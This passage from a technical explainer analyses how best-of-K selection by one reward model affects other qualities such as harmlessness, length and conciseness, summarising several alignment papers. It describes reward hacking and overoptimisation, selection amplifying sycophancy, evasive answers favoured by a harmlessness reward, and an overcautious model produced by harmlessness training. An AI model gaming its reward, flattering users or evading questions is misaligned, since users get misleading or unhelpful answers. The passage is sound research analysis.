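which gives the figures in the table. At large K it grows roughly like √(K/2), much faster than the square root of ln K.

Harmlessness may well be a reward of this kind, with most answers acceptable and a few terrible. If 1% of answers recommend petrol and score −1, and all others score 0, the standard deviation is 0.0995. If the petrol answers also score highest on helpfulness, best-of-64 returns one 47.4% of the time, and average harmlessness falls by 0.464, or 4.7 standard deviations. That is twice the largest loss in the normal case. This loss is still within the sub-Gaussian limit, because the smallest valid σ for such a lopsided reward is about 0.33, more than three times the standard deviation. But a developer who used the standard deviation as σ would wrongly conclude that the loss could not exceed 2.52 standard deviations.

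### Best-of-8 and response length

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) concluded in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* that best-of-K is essentially the best way to raise the selection reward "while minimally affecting off-target aspects" of the responses. This seems to suggest that best-of-K barely affects other qualities.

The theory concerns the win rate, which is the probability that a returned response scores higher than a fresh response from the reference model. For best-of-K, the win rate is K/(K + 1) if ties are negligible. The K candidates and the fresh response are K + 1 draws from the same model, so each is equally likely to score highest. Best-of-K loses only if the fresh response scores highest, which has probability 1/(K + 1).

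Gui and colleagues then looked for the method with the highest win rate for a given KL divergence. This optimal method multiplies each response's probability by a factor proportional to $e^{cF}$, where c sets the size of the shift, whereas best-of-K multiplies it by $K F^{K-1}$. The two methods' win rates differ by less than one percentage point at K = 2, and by less at larger K.

*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proved that for very long responses, best-of-K becomes equivalent to the best possible training under a KL limit. The proof assumes that the model chooses each token independently of the earlier ones and that the reward is a sum over tokens. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) extends the analysis to models whose tokens depend on earlier ones.

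For their experiment, Gui and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8b, a small language model, on two tasks:

- **Dialogue:** 106,754 training conversations from Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset, restricted to responses under 500 characters.
- **Summarisation:** 92,831 training examples from a dataset of summaries of online posts.

The same existing reward model picked the winners and scored the results. The team compared best-of-8 with several models trained by other methods. Some were trained with DPO or IPO, which learn directly from pairs of better and worse responses. Others were trained with BoNBoN, the team's own method for teaching a model to imitate best-of-K with only one draw per answer.

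Best-of-8 had a high win rate, as the theory predicts (8/9, or 89%), and changed the average response length only slightly. BoNBoN's results were close to those of best-of-8. DPO and IPO models with win rates similar to BoNBoN's changed the length far more, in some cases nearly doubling it.

Part of this difference comes from the training methods. IPO's objective depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the better and the worse response. Training can therefore lower both, as long as it lowers the worse one more, and this moves probability to other responses. Gui and colleagues found that it tended to go to very long responses, even when IPO trained on the best and worst of eight. Best-of-K can't shift probability in this way because it only returns what the reference model wrote. The comparison is therefore good evidence that selection avoids some side effects of training, but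 it doesn't rule out losses caused by selection itself.

### Why a small shift can still be costly

The optimality result counts only the total change to the responses and treats all changes as equally undesirable. For example, choosing the shortest of 8 responses gives a nearly optimal win rate on brevity, but in the normal model it shortens the average response by 1.42 standard deviations.

Gui and colleagues acknowledge this weakness of the KL divergence, and they report that their estimates of it missed large differences in length.

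The length result is therefore best read as a measurement of one correlation. If best-of-8 changes length by only 0.1 standard deviations, the normal model implies a within-prompt correlation of about 0.07 between that reward model's scores and length. Another reward model's scores could correlate much more strongly with length. The dialogue data's 500-character cut-off also left less variation in length to select from. Wasp answer D, at 410 words, would have been several times over that limit. The experiment tracked only length and KL divergence, so it can't show what happened to harmlessness.

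K = 8 is also small. In the curved example of the previous section, the other reward's average was still rising at K = 8 and had fallen well below its peak by K = 64. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) reaches a compatible conclusion about the true quality of responses. If the reward model rarely disagrees with the true reward about which of two typical responses is better, best-of-K with a well-tuned K achieves the best possible true win rate. If K is too large, the method can still pick poor responses that score well.

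The petrol answers show how this can happen. Suppose a reward model ranks every pair of answers correctly, except that it ranks the worst 1% of answers above all the others. It then disagrees with the true reward on only about 2% of pairs. The true win rate of best-of-K is 82% at K = 8 and at its peak near K = 10, but it drops to 52% by K = 64, barely better than not selecting at all.

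## Why helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness conflict

Among responses to the same prompt, harmlessness and conciseness can correlate negatively with helpfulness for different reasons. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the data used to train models on preferences, lists helpfulness against harmlessness and completeness against conciseness as trade-offs that appear when developers optimise a single reward. The trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness depends mostly on what the user asked for. Completeness conflicts with conciseness partly because longer answers contain more, and partly because raters and reward models give credit for length itself.

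### Harmful requests and ordinary ones

Slides presenting *Safe RLHF*, a training method that treats helpfulness and harmlessness as separate objectives, give an extreme example in which a user asks for help in becoming a serial killer. One response declines and is labeled "safe but helpless". The other begins to explain the planning and patience required and is labeled "unsafe but helpful". Both rewards depend mainly on whether the response complies, and complying raises the helpfulness reward but lowers the harmlessness reward.

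Suppose that complying with a request adds a points to a response's helpfulness and takes b points off its harmlessness, and that the reference model complies with probability p. If nothing else links the two rewards, their covariance across responses to that prompt is

$$-\,a\,b\,p\,(1-p)$$

For a workout plan, the covariance is close to zero because complying does no harm, so b is close to zero, and the model nearly always complies, so p is close to 1. The covariance is also zero for a harmful request that the model always refuses, since all K candidates are refusals. A small p also gives a small covariance, but this is less reassuring than it seems because selection can make rare compliance common, as with the petrol answers.

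How much harmlessness falls on average therefore depends on the mix of prompts. Here is an invented example with two of them:

- **Insults to send to a neighbour.** The reference model refuses nine times in ten, and the helpfulness reward ranks every list of insults above every refusal. Best-of-16 returns insults 81% of the time.
- **A workout plan.** The reference model gives dangerous advice 2% of the time, such as telling a beginner to train through back pain. This is also bad advice, so it scores in the bottom half on helpfulness, and best-of-16 almost never returns it.

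| Share of requests that ask for insults | Harmful answers at K = 1 | Harmful answers at K = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 8.1% |
| 50% | 6.0% | 40.7% |

Selecting by helpfulness makes the system less harmful on average if fewer than 2.7% of requests ask for insults, and more harmful if more do. A developer who tested on everyday traffic could find that it improves harmlessness on those prompts, while one who tested on harmful requests would see a severe loss. In every row of the table, someone who asks for insults gets them eight times as often as they would without selection.

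### Evidence on helpfulness and harmlessness

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) analyzed the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness in Anthropic's early assistants. They collected separate preference data for each and mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked the models for assistance with tasks. For harmlessness, they wrote prompts intended to provoke harmful responses, a practice called red teaming.

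*Constitutional AI* (2022), a follow-up to this work, reports that a model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data was significantly more harmless than one trained on helpfulness data alone. This shows that the harmlessness data added something the helpfulness data lacked, but not that training on helpfulness made a model more harmful than before. The way the data were collected suggests why a helpfulness reward might favour compliance with harmful requests. If its training examples are mostly ordinary tasks, fuller compliance is nearly always the better choice in them.

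*RMB*, a later benchmark by Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), tested whether the same reward model can judge both qualities. It uses 2,134 ordinary prompts and 1,021 red-teaming prompts, mainly from real conversations, with responses from 14 language models. GPT-4 scored the responses to ordinary prompts for helpfulness and those to red-teaming prompts for harmlessness. In the best-of-N test, a reward model passes an item only if it ranks a good response above each of several worse ones. The table gives the share of items passed by six of the 19 models tested, which were current in 2024. Some are general-purpose language models instructed to act as judges.

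| Reward model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.5% | 51.8% |
| Eurus-RM-7b | 67.9% | 54.3% |
| GPT-4o | 63.9% | 68.2% |
| ArmoRM | 63.6% | 49.7% |
| Starling-RM-34B | 60.4% | 67.4% |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 28.9% | 24.9% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best judge of helpfulness, failed almost half of the harmlessness items. Zhou and colleagues ranked ten leading reward models on helpfulness and on harmlessness and found a correlation of −0.57 between the two rankings, which they interpret as a trade-off.

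That correlation is weak evidence of a trade-off. Across all 19 models, the two best-of-N scores have a correlation of about +0.78, because models that are poor at one task are usually poor at the other. Restricting the comparison to the strongest models pushes the correlation down, because a model that is mediocre on one goal can be among them only if it is very good on the other. Some of the general-purpose models also scored lower on harmlessness because their safety policies led them to give neutral verdicts on harmful material. Both correlations compare the accuracy of reward models, so neither is a within-prompt correlation. The benchmark does show that a reward model chosen for its accuracy on helpfulness may be inaccurate on harmlessness.

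Preference data provide more direct evidence, because each pair contains two responses to the same prompt. Xu, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Consistency*, examined HelpSteer2, a dataset of helpfulness comparisons. In 40% of the pairs, the winning response was no better than the losing one on harmlessness. They present this as a sign of conflict, but if the two qualities were unrelated, the figure would be about 50%. The more helpful response was also the more harmless one in the other 60%. For jointly normal rewards, the probability that two responses to a prompt are in the same order on both rewards is

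$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

so 60% agreement corresponds to a within-prompt correlation of about +0.3. This is only a rough conversion, since the real rewards may not be normal and the dataset's labels contain errors.

Yet training on helpfulness data greatly reduced harmlessness. Xu and colleagues first trained a language model for harmlessness with DPO, on pairs from a safety dataset. They then used it to score the responses in a helpfulness dataset for harmlessness, and divided the pairs by whether the preferred response was also the more harmless one. They trained one copy of the model on all the pairs and one on each group. A safety classifier measured how often the copies responded harmlessly to AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. GPT-4o judged helpfulness by comparing the copies' answers to general instructions with those of the model before any of this training.

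| Helpfulness data used | Harmless responses | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (harmlessness training only) | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| All pairs | 56.5% | 72.3% |
| Conflicting pairs only | 43.1% | 74.1% |
| Agreeing pairs only | 91.0% | 43.4% |

(The paper's appendix says the data came from HelpSteer2, but the figures for all pairs match those the paper gives elsewhere for another dataset, UltraFeedback.)

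The agreeing pairs preserved harmlessness but produced only about a fifth of the helpfulness gain. One likely explanation is that the harmlessness training had made the model overcautious. Its win rate of 35.9% means its answers were worse than the original model's more often than not. The quickest way to improve them may have been to make the model comply more readily, including with harmful requests.

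Xu and colleagues then tried to obtain better pairs with a method they call Reward Consistency Sampling. For each prompt, they generated eight new responses, added the original two, and considered only pairs in which one response beat the other on both rewards. Every prompt had at least one such pair, and they chose the one with the largest difference in helpfulness. Finding a pair for every prompt is weak evidence that the two goals are easy to reconcile, because ten responses contain no such pair only if the harmlessness ranking is the exact reverse of the helpfulness ranking. If the rewards were unrelated, this would happen about once in 3.6 million prompts, and it would still be rare if they had a moderate negative correlation.

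A more informative test dropped the requirement that the rewards agree. On the HelpSteer2 prompts, choosing pairs by the helpfulness gap alone produced a model with a 69.6% win rate and 70.0% harmless responses. Requiring agreement lowered the win rate to 62.9% and raised the share of harmless responses to 84.2%. The conflict was smaller than in the first experiment, but it remained even with ten responses to choose from.

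### Why longer answers score as more helpful

In the wasp example, answer B is longer than answer A because it also covers which spray to buy and how to use it. A user who wants to deal with the nest will find those details useful. Any measure of helpfulness that gives credit for useful content will therefore tend to rise with length, even if nobody prefers long answers for their own sake.

When responses are scored by rubric, a grader checks each one against a list of criteria. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an analysis by Mahmoud and colleagues in which 90.2% of the rubric weight lay on criteria that require something to be present. Among responses to the same prompt, longer ones satisfied more of these criteria, but not more of the criteria that require something, such as a false claim, to be absent. A rubric made up almost entirely of things to include will therefore reward length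 unless it also penalises padding.

RMB's helpfulness labels were made in a similar way. GPT-4 listed up to five key features of a good response to each prompt and scored responses higher the more of these features they had. In helpfulness pairs whose responses fall in different length bands, the longer response is preferred in 3,990 cases and the shorter in 1,571. If pairs within a band split evenly, the longer response is preferred about 62% of the time overall. For jointly normal rewards, this means a correlation of about −0.37 between helpfulness and conciseness. Selecting by helpfulness at K = 16 would then lower conciseness by about 0.65 standard deviations. The drop could be smaller for a single reference model, because RMB's responses come from many models and the better ones may write more.

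Some of the reward that longer responses get has nothing to do with their content. *Reward Bias Substitution* notes that longer responses are over-represented among the chosen responses in preference datasets. Bradley–Terry training uses any feature that helps predict the annotators' choices, so a reward model can learn to reward length itself. It may then score a padded answer above a short one with the same content.

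Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models for length bias in *One Bias After Another*. For each GSM8K problem, they used a correct answer of about 171 words, an incorrect one of about 184 words, and a padded version of the correct answer of about 477 words. A reward model without length bias should score the correct answer above the incorrect one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded. None of the five did. The oldest, built on the DeBERTa language model, scored correct answers of normal length above incorrect ones no more often than chance, but it often scored the padded correct answer above the incorrect one, evidently because of its length.

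Several of the newer reward models were biased towards short answers. Their developers had trained them on data curated to remove the preference for long answers, and they sometimes scored a short incorrect answer above a padded correct one. Selecting with such a model could make responses shorter and less accurate as K grows. Old findings that reward models favour long answers may not hold for a current model, so both the direction and the size of its length bias need to be measured.

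Fein and colleagues also reduced the bias without retraining. They computed the average difference between a reward model's internal representations of padded and short correct answers, then removed that component before the model calculated its score. The gap between short and padded answers shrank, and accuracy on the short answers held steady, so at least part of the length bias can be separated from the judgement of quality. But they warn that corrections based on the length of responses pooled across prompts may not carry over to best-of-K.

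Correcting for length can also go too far, because the longer answer is sometimes better. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes experiments by Bu and colleagues with two ways of making a reward model less sensitive to length: balancing the lengths in the training data, and training separate outputs for length and quality. Both reduced the correlation with length, but they lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators prefer the longer response.

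### How much of the length is necessary

If most of the extra length were needed for helpfulness, a better reward model would still favour long answers. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) partly tested this in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*. They trained one reward model with ordinary Bradley–Terry training and another with an added penalty that keeps the rewards in each batch of examples summing to roughly zero, which discourages extreme scores. Both had 8 billion parameters and learned from the same preference data. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, one against each reward model.

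| Language model | Average length (starting model = 100) | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 100 | 2.59% |
| Trained with the ordinary reward model | 97 | 8.41% |
| Trained with the more robust reward model | 60 | 9.02% |

With the more robust reward model, the answers were 40% shorter than the starting model's and had a higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares answers. Hong and colleagues describe the improvement in win rate as 7%, but this is relative to the ordinary reward model, and the absolute difference is 0.61 percentage points.

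This suggests that much of the text in the starting model's answers was padding, which training could remove without making the answers worse. Even training with the ordinary reward model more than tripled the win rate while slightly shortening the answers.

There are two reasons for caution. The win rate is adjusted for length, so it doesn't show that GPT-4 or a user would have liked the shorter answers as much without the adjustment. Also, reinforcement learning can teach a model to write short answers it rarely wrote before, while best-of-16 only selects from the candidates it is given. If all of them are padded, even a perfect reward model will pick a padded answer.

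The size of the conflict also depends on how conciseness is defined. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska et al., 2026) defines a concise response as one that is appropriately brief, specific to the query and free of unnecessary information. By this definition, a 120-word answer about wasps can be as concise as a 30-word one if every sentence is useful. Measuring conciseness by word count ignores this and makes the conflict with helpfulness look larger. The broader definition is harder to apply. Human annotators agreed with a language model's verdicts on conciseness only 63.2% of the time, compared with 98.4% for safety.

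### When the rewards rise together

Refusals vary in helpfulness. Someone who asks for a stranger's home address might get a bare refusal or one that explains how to contact the person through a public office. Both protect the stranger, but the second also helps the user. Zhou and colleagues labelled RMB so that, of two equally harmless responses, the one that offers more guidance scores higher. Janiak and colleagues measure the same quality separately, by checking whether a model that refuses a harmful request also suggests an acceptable alternative. If the reference model reliably refuses a request, selecting by helpfulness can therefore improve the refusals without making them less safe.

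Training results also show that helpfulness and harmlessness can improve together. Anthropic (2023) reported that crowdworkers judged models trained with its constitutional method, which uses a written list of principles, both more helpful and more harmless than models trained with standard human feedback. It attributed this to the models being less evasive, since they engaged with requests and often explained their refusals. This compares differently trained models, so it doesn't give the correlation between the two qualities across one model's responses.

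Helpfulness and conciseness do not always conflict. Zhou and colleagues note that people prefer a concise answer when they ask for a summary, though not necessarily when they ask for creative writing. If a prompt asks for a two-sentence summary of an article, a reward model that rewards following the instruction will score a two-sentence answer above a two-page one, so selecting by helpfulness will make the responses shorter.

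When a request is harmful, the more harmless response is often also the more concise one, because refusing takes fewer words than giving instructions. In RMB's harmlessness pairs, the preferred response is in a shorter length band than the rejected one 2,464 times and in a longer band 2,063 times. The margin is small, perhaps because RMB labels refusals with guidance as better than bare refusals, which are shorter.

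## What experiments found as K increased

We can test the formula by selecting responses by a single reward at several values of K and recording the averages of the other rewards. For example, we can select by helpfulness and plot average helpfulness on the horizontal axis and average harmlessness on the vertical axis, with one point for each K. If the rewards are jointly normal, the points lie on a straight line that starts at the reference model's averages and slopes down if ρ is negative. If the points curve or turn back, the relation between the rewards isn't linear.

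Yoon and colleagues used best-of-K to demonstrate a rule that selects by whichever criterion is worst, and suggested looking for more practical algorithms. Son and colleagues later compared such a rule with selection on one reward at a time, in a paper that appeared as a preprint in 2025 and at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. Six of the seven researchers who wrote the earlier paper also wrote this one.

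### Selecting for helpfulness or for harmlessness

The reference model was gemma-2-2b-it, a small chat model with about 2 billion parameters. Son and colleagues gave it 1,024 test prompts from Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset and allowed up to 256 tokens (words or parts of words) per answer. The two GPT-2-based reward models scored the finished answers. Each run selected from K = 2, 4, 8 or 16 answers by helpfulness alone, harmlessness alone, the equally weighted average of the two, or a rule that favours whichever reward is lower.

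As K increased over the range tested, the average rewards moved steadily away from those of the reference model. Son and colleagues conclude that the methods they compared with their own "end up sacrificing one of the objectives".

The two averages appear only in a graph, with no table of losses, so the result can't be used to estimate ρ. "Sacrificing" an objective could mean that harmlessness fell below the reference model's average, which would imply a negative correlation with helpfulness. It could also mean that harmlessness rose by less than it would have under a balanced rule, which is what a small positive correlation predicts.

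The scoring is also weak because the team trained its selection models to predict the scores of the same two reward models that later graded the answers, so any quirk in those scores counted as an improvement. The method's advantage was smaller in the GPT-4o evaluation. In the 2025 version, the team's method beat the reference model on over 70% of prompts when the reward models compared the lower of each answer's two scores. In the 2026 version, it won on 59.1% when GPT-4o judged harmlessness and helpfulness separately.

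An example in the paper's appendix shows how much harmlessness scores can differ between two answers that many readers would call harmless. A user asks for a bad word, and both answers decline and offer to talk about language instead, but one scores 0.31 on harmlessness and the other 1.52. Son and colleagues explain that the lower-scoring answer suggests topics that could still be unsafe, such as euphemisms and satire.

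### Choosing a block at a time

These runs did not choose between whole answers. They used blockwise selection, which repeats best-of-K on short stretches of text:

1. The reference model writes K possible continuations of the answer so far, each B tokens long.
2. A value function scores each continuation. This is a model that predicts the final reward if the reference model wrote the rest of the answer unaided.
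3. The system keeps the continuation with the highest score and returns to step 1, until the answer is complete.

If B is at least as long as the answer, the method makes only one choice and is the same as ordinary best-of-K. Son and colleagues mostly used blocks of 16 tokens. They trained the value function on four answers to each training prompt. They started from the weights of the harmlessness reward model and added an output for each of the two rewards.

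For the wasp question, the first choice might be between "Call a pest controller" and "You can do this tonight". If the system chooses the second for its helpfulness, every later candidate continues from there. The next choice might be between fetching a ladder and putting on protective clothing. After fifteen such choices, the system can end up with an answer that the reference model would almost never have written. Under the reference model, the probability that all fifteen blocks rank in the top sixteenth is about one in $10^{18}$.

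The KL divergence shows the same thing. Each block can add as much of it as a single best-of-K choice, so the upper bound grows with the number of blocks:

$$\mathrm{KL} \le n\left(\ln K - \frac{K-1}{K}\right)$$

where n is the number of blocks. For equally weighted selection at K = 16 with 16-token blocks, Son and colleagues report an upper bound of 28.1, against 1.84 for one choice among 16 whole answers. The ratio implies about 15 blocks per answer. A single choice would need more than four trillion candidates to reach the same bound.

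By the sub-Gaussian limit from earlier, a KL divergence of 28.1 would allow another reward to fall by up to 7.5 standard deviations, compared with up to 1.92 for ordinary best-of-16. The true KL divergence may be well below 28.1, because a 16-token block often has only a few likely versions, and extra candidates then repeat one another.

A simple model gives a better idea of what to expect. Suppose an answer's reward is the sum of n independent contributions, one from each block, with equal variances. Each contribution then has a standard deviation of σ/√n. Choosing the best of K in every block gains m(K) × σ/√n each time, and n such gains add up to

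$$\sqrt{n} \times m(K) \times \sigma$$

If the two rewards' contributions have correlation ρ within each block, the other reward changes by ρ × √n × m(K) × σ₂. With n = 15 blocks, every gain and loss is 3.9 times as large as when selecting whole answers. At ρ = −0.4 and K = 16, harmlessness would fall by 2.7 standard deviations instead of 0.71. The ratio of loss to gain would stay the same.

This model doesn't fit every quality. When a user asks for insults, the first few words of the response often determine whether the language model complies. Once the first block determines this, later blocks add little to the harm, so the loss should be close to that of ordinary best-of-K. Length is different because the response can end or continue at nearly every block.

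Blockwise selection also takes longer. With K = 16 on one graphics processor, Son and colleagues measured 3.14 seconds per 100 tokens for standard blockwise selection, 1.0 for ordinary best-of-K and 0.32 for a single answer from the reference model. They still consider blockwise selection more efficient, because with 4 candidates it achieved a higher worst-case reward than ordinary best-of-K did with 16.

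Even so, selection seems to change the model's behaviour less than some kinds of training do. A version of the model trained on the equally weighted rewards with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, had a KL divergence from the reference model of 336 and a worst-case reward of 0.78. Equally weighted selection with 256-token blocks and K = 16 reached a worst-case reward of 0.71 with a KL divergence of at most 2.9.

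### The shape of the curves

Son and colleagues report how the worst-case reward, the lower of the two, changed with K. The table shows their figures for equally weighted selection. Each "line" column gives the values expected if the worst-case reward rose in proportion to m(K), with the line drawn through the results for K = 2 and K = 16.

| K | m(K) | 256-token blocks | Line | 16-token blocks | Line |
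|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.12 | 1.12 |

The measured values are within about 0.02 of the line at both block sizes. A curve that rises by the same amount with every doubling of K fits slightly less well, but four points are too few to reliably distinguish the curve from the line. The values also show no sign of a turning point. Between K = 8 and K = 16, the other reward rose by 0.10 and 0.16 at the two block sizes, whereas it had almost stopped rising over that range in the earlier example of a curved relation.

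This is only an indirect test of the formula for other rewards, because both rewards helped to choose the answer. The diminishing returns of the normal model also appeared with real reward models and a real language model, but the test doesn't show what happens to harmlessness when helpfulness alone determines the choice.

The size of the effect fits the prediction less well than its shape does. The reported KL bounds for 256-token blocks are about 1.6 times those for a single choice, which suggests that many answers ran into a second block. Going from 1.6 blocks to about 15 should make the line about three times as steep, but the measured line was only 1.6 times as steep. Errors in the value function, which has to predict an answer's reward from its opening, would explain part of the gap. The rewards may also not be sums of independent contributions from each block. For example, a safety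 warning in the second block makes another one in the fifth much less useful.

Even a perfect fit up to K = 16 would not show what happens at larger K. *Whether or Where?* (2026) distinguishes whether the true quality of the selected responses can fall as K grows, at what K the fall begins, and how fast quality falls. An experiment that stops at 16 candidates can detect a fall only if it begins before K = 16.

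When selecting among whole answers, plotting a much finer curve takes little extra computation, because one stored pool of scored responses per prompt can be reused for every K up to the pool's size, as in the GSM8K test by Schweisthal and colleagues. Sixteen stored answers per prompt would give fifteen points beyond K = 1, compared with four in the experiment above. Blockwise selection needs a separate run for every value of K, because each choice changes the text that later candidates continue.

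### Conciseness and safety on UltraFeedback

Son and colleagues also used five rewards from ArmoRM to test 1,000 UltraFeedback prompts, with tasks ranging from writing code to finding an analogy. In the 2025 version of the paper, the rewards were conciseness, instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and conciseness had the worst result. The 2026 version replaces conciseness with ArmoRM's safety score in its main results, where safety had the worst result. It moves the results without safety to an appendix.

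The two versions therefore don't disagree about which quality suffers most. In each, the one reward that conflicted with the other four came last. If the only rewards had been instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, there might have been little conflict, because a good answer tends to do well on all of them.

In the 2026 version, with 16 candidates and blocks of 4 tokens, selecting by instruction-following alone reduced safety but improved the other objectives. One plausible reason is that following instructions closely includes following harmful ones. K was fixed at 16 in this comparison, so it doesn't show how the loss in safety changed as K increased.

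Such short blocks also make the result harder to apply to ordinary best-of-K. With 4-token blocks, an answer of 128 tokens, the maximum length in the value function's training data, would involve 32 choices. When the team varied the block size from 4 to 128 tokens, the worst-case reward improved most with blocks of 16 or 32. Son and colleagues suggest that the value function predicts differences in the final rewards less accurately when the blocks are very short. Such errors could cause part of the loss of safety at 4 tokens, and they wouldn't arise in a single choice among finished answers.

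Selecting by the average of all five rewards also sacrificed safety. This may seem odd, since safety made up a fifth of the average. But for standardised rewards, the covariance between one reward and the sum of all five is

$$1 + \rho_1 + \rho_2 + \rho_3 + \rho_4$$

where the four correlations are those between that reward and each of the others. If they add up to less than −1, selecting by the average lowers the reward in the normal model. An average correlation of −0.25 is the break-even point. The rough estimate of −0.37 between helpfulness and conciseness, from the RMB benchmark, would be more than enough if all four correlations were that strong.

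In an example from the 2025 version, this happened to conciseness. A user asked for a process described with a template, using the phrase "Digestion is to food as coding is to software development". Selecting by the average gave an 80-word answer that labelled each part of the phrase, defined digestion and coding, and then explained the comparison again. The rule that favours the lowest reward put most of its weight on conciseness for most of the answer, and gave a 58-word answer. Both answers repeat the phrase and explain it, so the extra 22 words seem to add little.

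Other selection rewards may leave length almost untouched, as in the experiment by Gui and colleagues, where best-of-8 barely changed it.

### Evasive and flattering answers

In an earlier study, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic tested larger models, with up to 52 billion parameters. In one condition, the model wrote 16 replies to each message, a preference model ranked them by harmlessness, and crowdworkers saw the two least harmful. The crowdworkers found this system the hardest to provoke into harmful behaviour, but the researchers noted that it tended to avoid harm by being evasive.

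Here, choosing by harmlessness lowers helpfulness, instead of the other way around. Suppose a model evades a question 20% of the time, and the harmlessness reward ranks every evasive reply above every direct one. Best-of-16 then returns an evasive reply 97% of the time. The experiment used only one value of K, and the researchers reported evasiveness as an impression instead of measuring it with a reward, so there is no curve to compare with the formula.

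Another side effect is sycophancy, in which a model agrees with or flatters the user at the expense of the truth. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) reported that optimising responses against preference models, including by best-of-N, sometimes sacrificed truthfulness for sycophancy. People often like to hear that they are right, so a reward model trained on their choices can learn to reward agreement.

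*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) works out when selection makes an undesirable behaviour like this more common. Let p be the share of the reference model's responses to a prompt that are sycophantic. Let $a_1$ be the average of $F^{K-1}$ among those responses and $a_0$ its average among the rest, where F is again the share of responses that a response outscores. The reweighting formula then gives

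$$\text{change in the sycophantic share} = p\,(1-p)\,K\,(a_1 - a_0)$$

At K = 2, $F^{K-1}$ is F, so sycophancy increases if sycophantic responses rank higher on average than the others. As K grows, only the highest-scoring responses affect whether sycophancy increases.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 10% of the responses agree with a user's mistaken claim. Half of these are warm and fluent and make up the top 5% by reward, while the other half are blatant flattery and make up the bottom 5%. The sycophantic responses have the same average rank as the rest, so best-of-2 returns one 10% of the time, as often as the reference model does. Best-of-4 returns one 19% of the time, and best-of-16 does so 56% of the time.

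*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* also tested how often a reward model favours sycophantic responses on benchmark datasets, and found that it does so for a "nontrivial fraction" of prompts.

### Seventy-five candidates for a robot's next move

Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applied best-of-K to one such model, with K up to 75. A verifier served as the reward model. It predicted a safety score and a task score for each candidate action, and the system selected an action by a weighted combination of the two.

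As K grew, selection more often picked actions for which the verifier's predictions were too optimistic. The regression argument explains this if we treat the verifier's error as the other reward. Overestimates raise the selection score, so the error is positively correlated with the score. The chosen action's average error therefore grows with m(K), even if the verifier's errors average zero across all candidates.

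The researchers then fixed K at 75 and tried choosing a candidate at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be chosen, instead of always taking the top scorer. They ran this on 60 test cases, repeating each ten times. Very strict selection favored candidates with overestimated scores, while very loose selection made too little use of the useful information in the scores. No single intermediate setting was best for both safety and task performance across every type of verifier error, and the paper describes the benefit as modest.

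In this experiment, the selection score included predicted safety. A larger K could still make the chosen actions less safe, because as K increased, the system more often chose actions whose scores the verifier had overestimated.

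## Losses caused by errors in the reward model

If harmlessness falls as K grows, the cause may be a real conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness or a faulty helpfulness score. If the conflict is real and the score is accurate, users get answers that are more helpful but less harmless. If the score is faulty, it can keep rising after the answers stop getting more helpful, which is called overoptimisation. Users may then get less harmless answers that are no more helpful. A better reward model can fix overoptimisation but not a real conflict.

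### Three curves to compare

To tell the two apart, a developer can plot the averages of the helpfulness score, true helpfulness and harmlessness against K. The developer must measure true helpfulness with something other than the reward model used to choose the responses, such as human judgement.

| Score | True helpfulness | Harmlessness | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Falls | Real conflict |
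| Rises | Stalls or falls | Little change | Overoptimisation |
| Rises | Rises, then falls | Falls | Both |

The score is no help by itself, because the average of the highest of K scores can't fall as K grows.

The first pattern has an exception. Write the score as true helpfulness plus an error. In the normal model, the change in harmlessness is proportional to

$$\mathrm{cov}(\text{helpfulness}, \text{harmlessness}) + \mathrm{cov}(\text{error}, \text{harmlessness})$$

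Only the first term reflects a real conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, meaning that choosing responses by their true helpfulness would also lower harmlessness. The second term is negative if the reward model overrates confident answers that leave out warnings. Harmlessness then falls even if the truly helpful answers are as safe as the rest.

### Why the winner tends to be overrated

Suppose four answers about the wasps' nest are equally helpful, each with a true value of 3, and the reward model's errors on them are −1, −0.5, +0.5 and +1. Although the errors average zero, best-of-4 returns the answer with the +1 error. That answer's score of 4 is one point above the average, but it is no more helpful to the user than the other three.

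Usually the candidates differ in quality too, so the winner is chosen partly because it is better and partly because the reward model overrates it. Suppose quality and error are independent and normal, each with a standard deviation of 1. The score is their sum, so it has a standard deviation of √2, and at K = 16 the winner's score is on average √2 × 1.77 = 2.50 above the mean. Quality and error have the same distribution, so each contributes half of this gain on average, or 1.25, and the split is equal at every K. True quality still rises by 71% of the gain that a perfect score would give, as in the earlier example.

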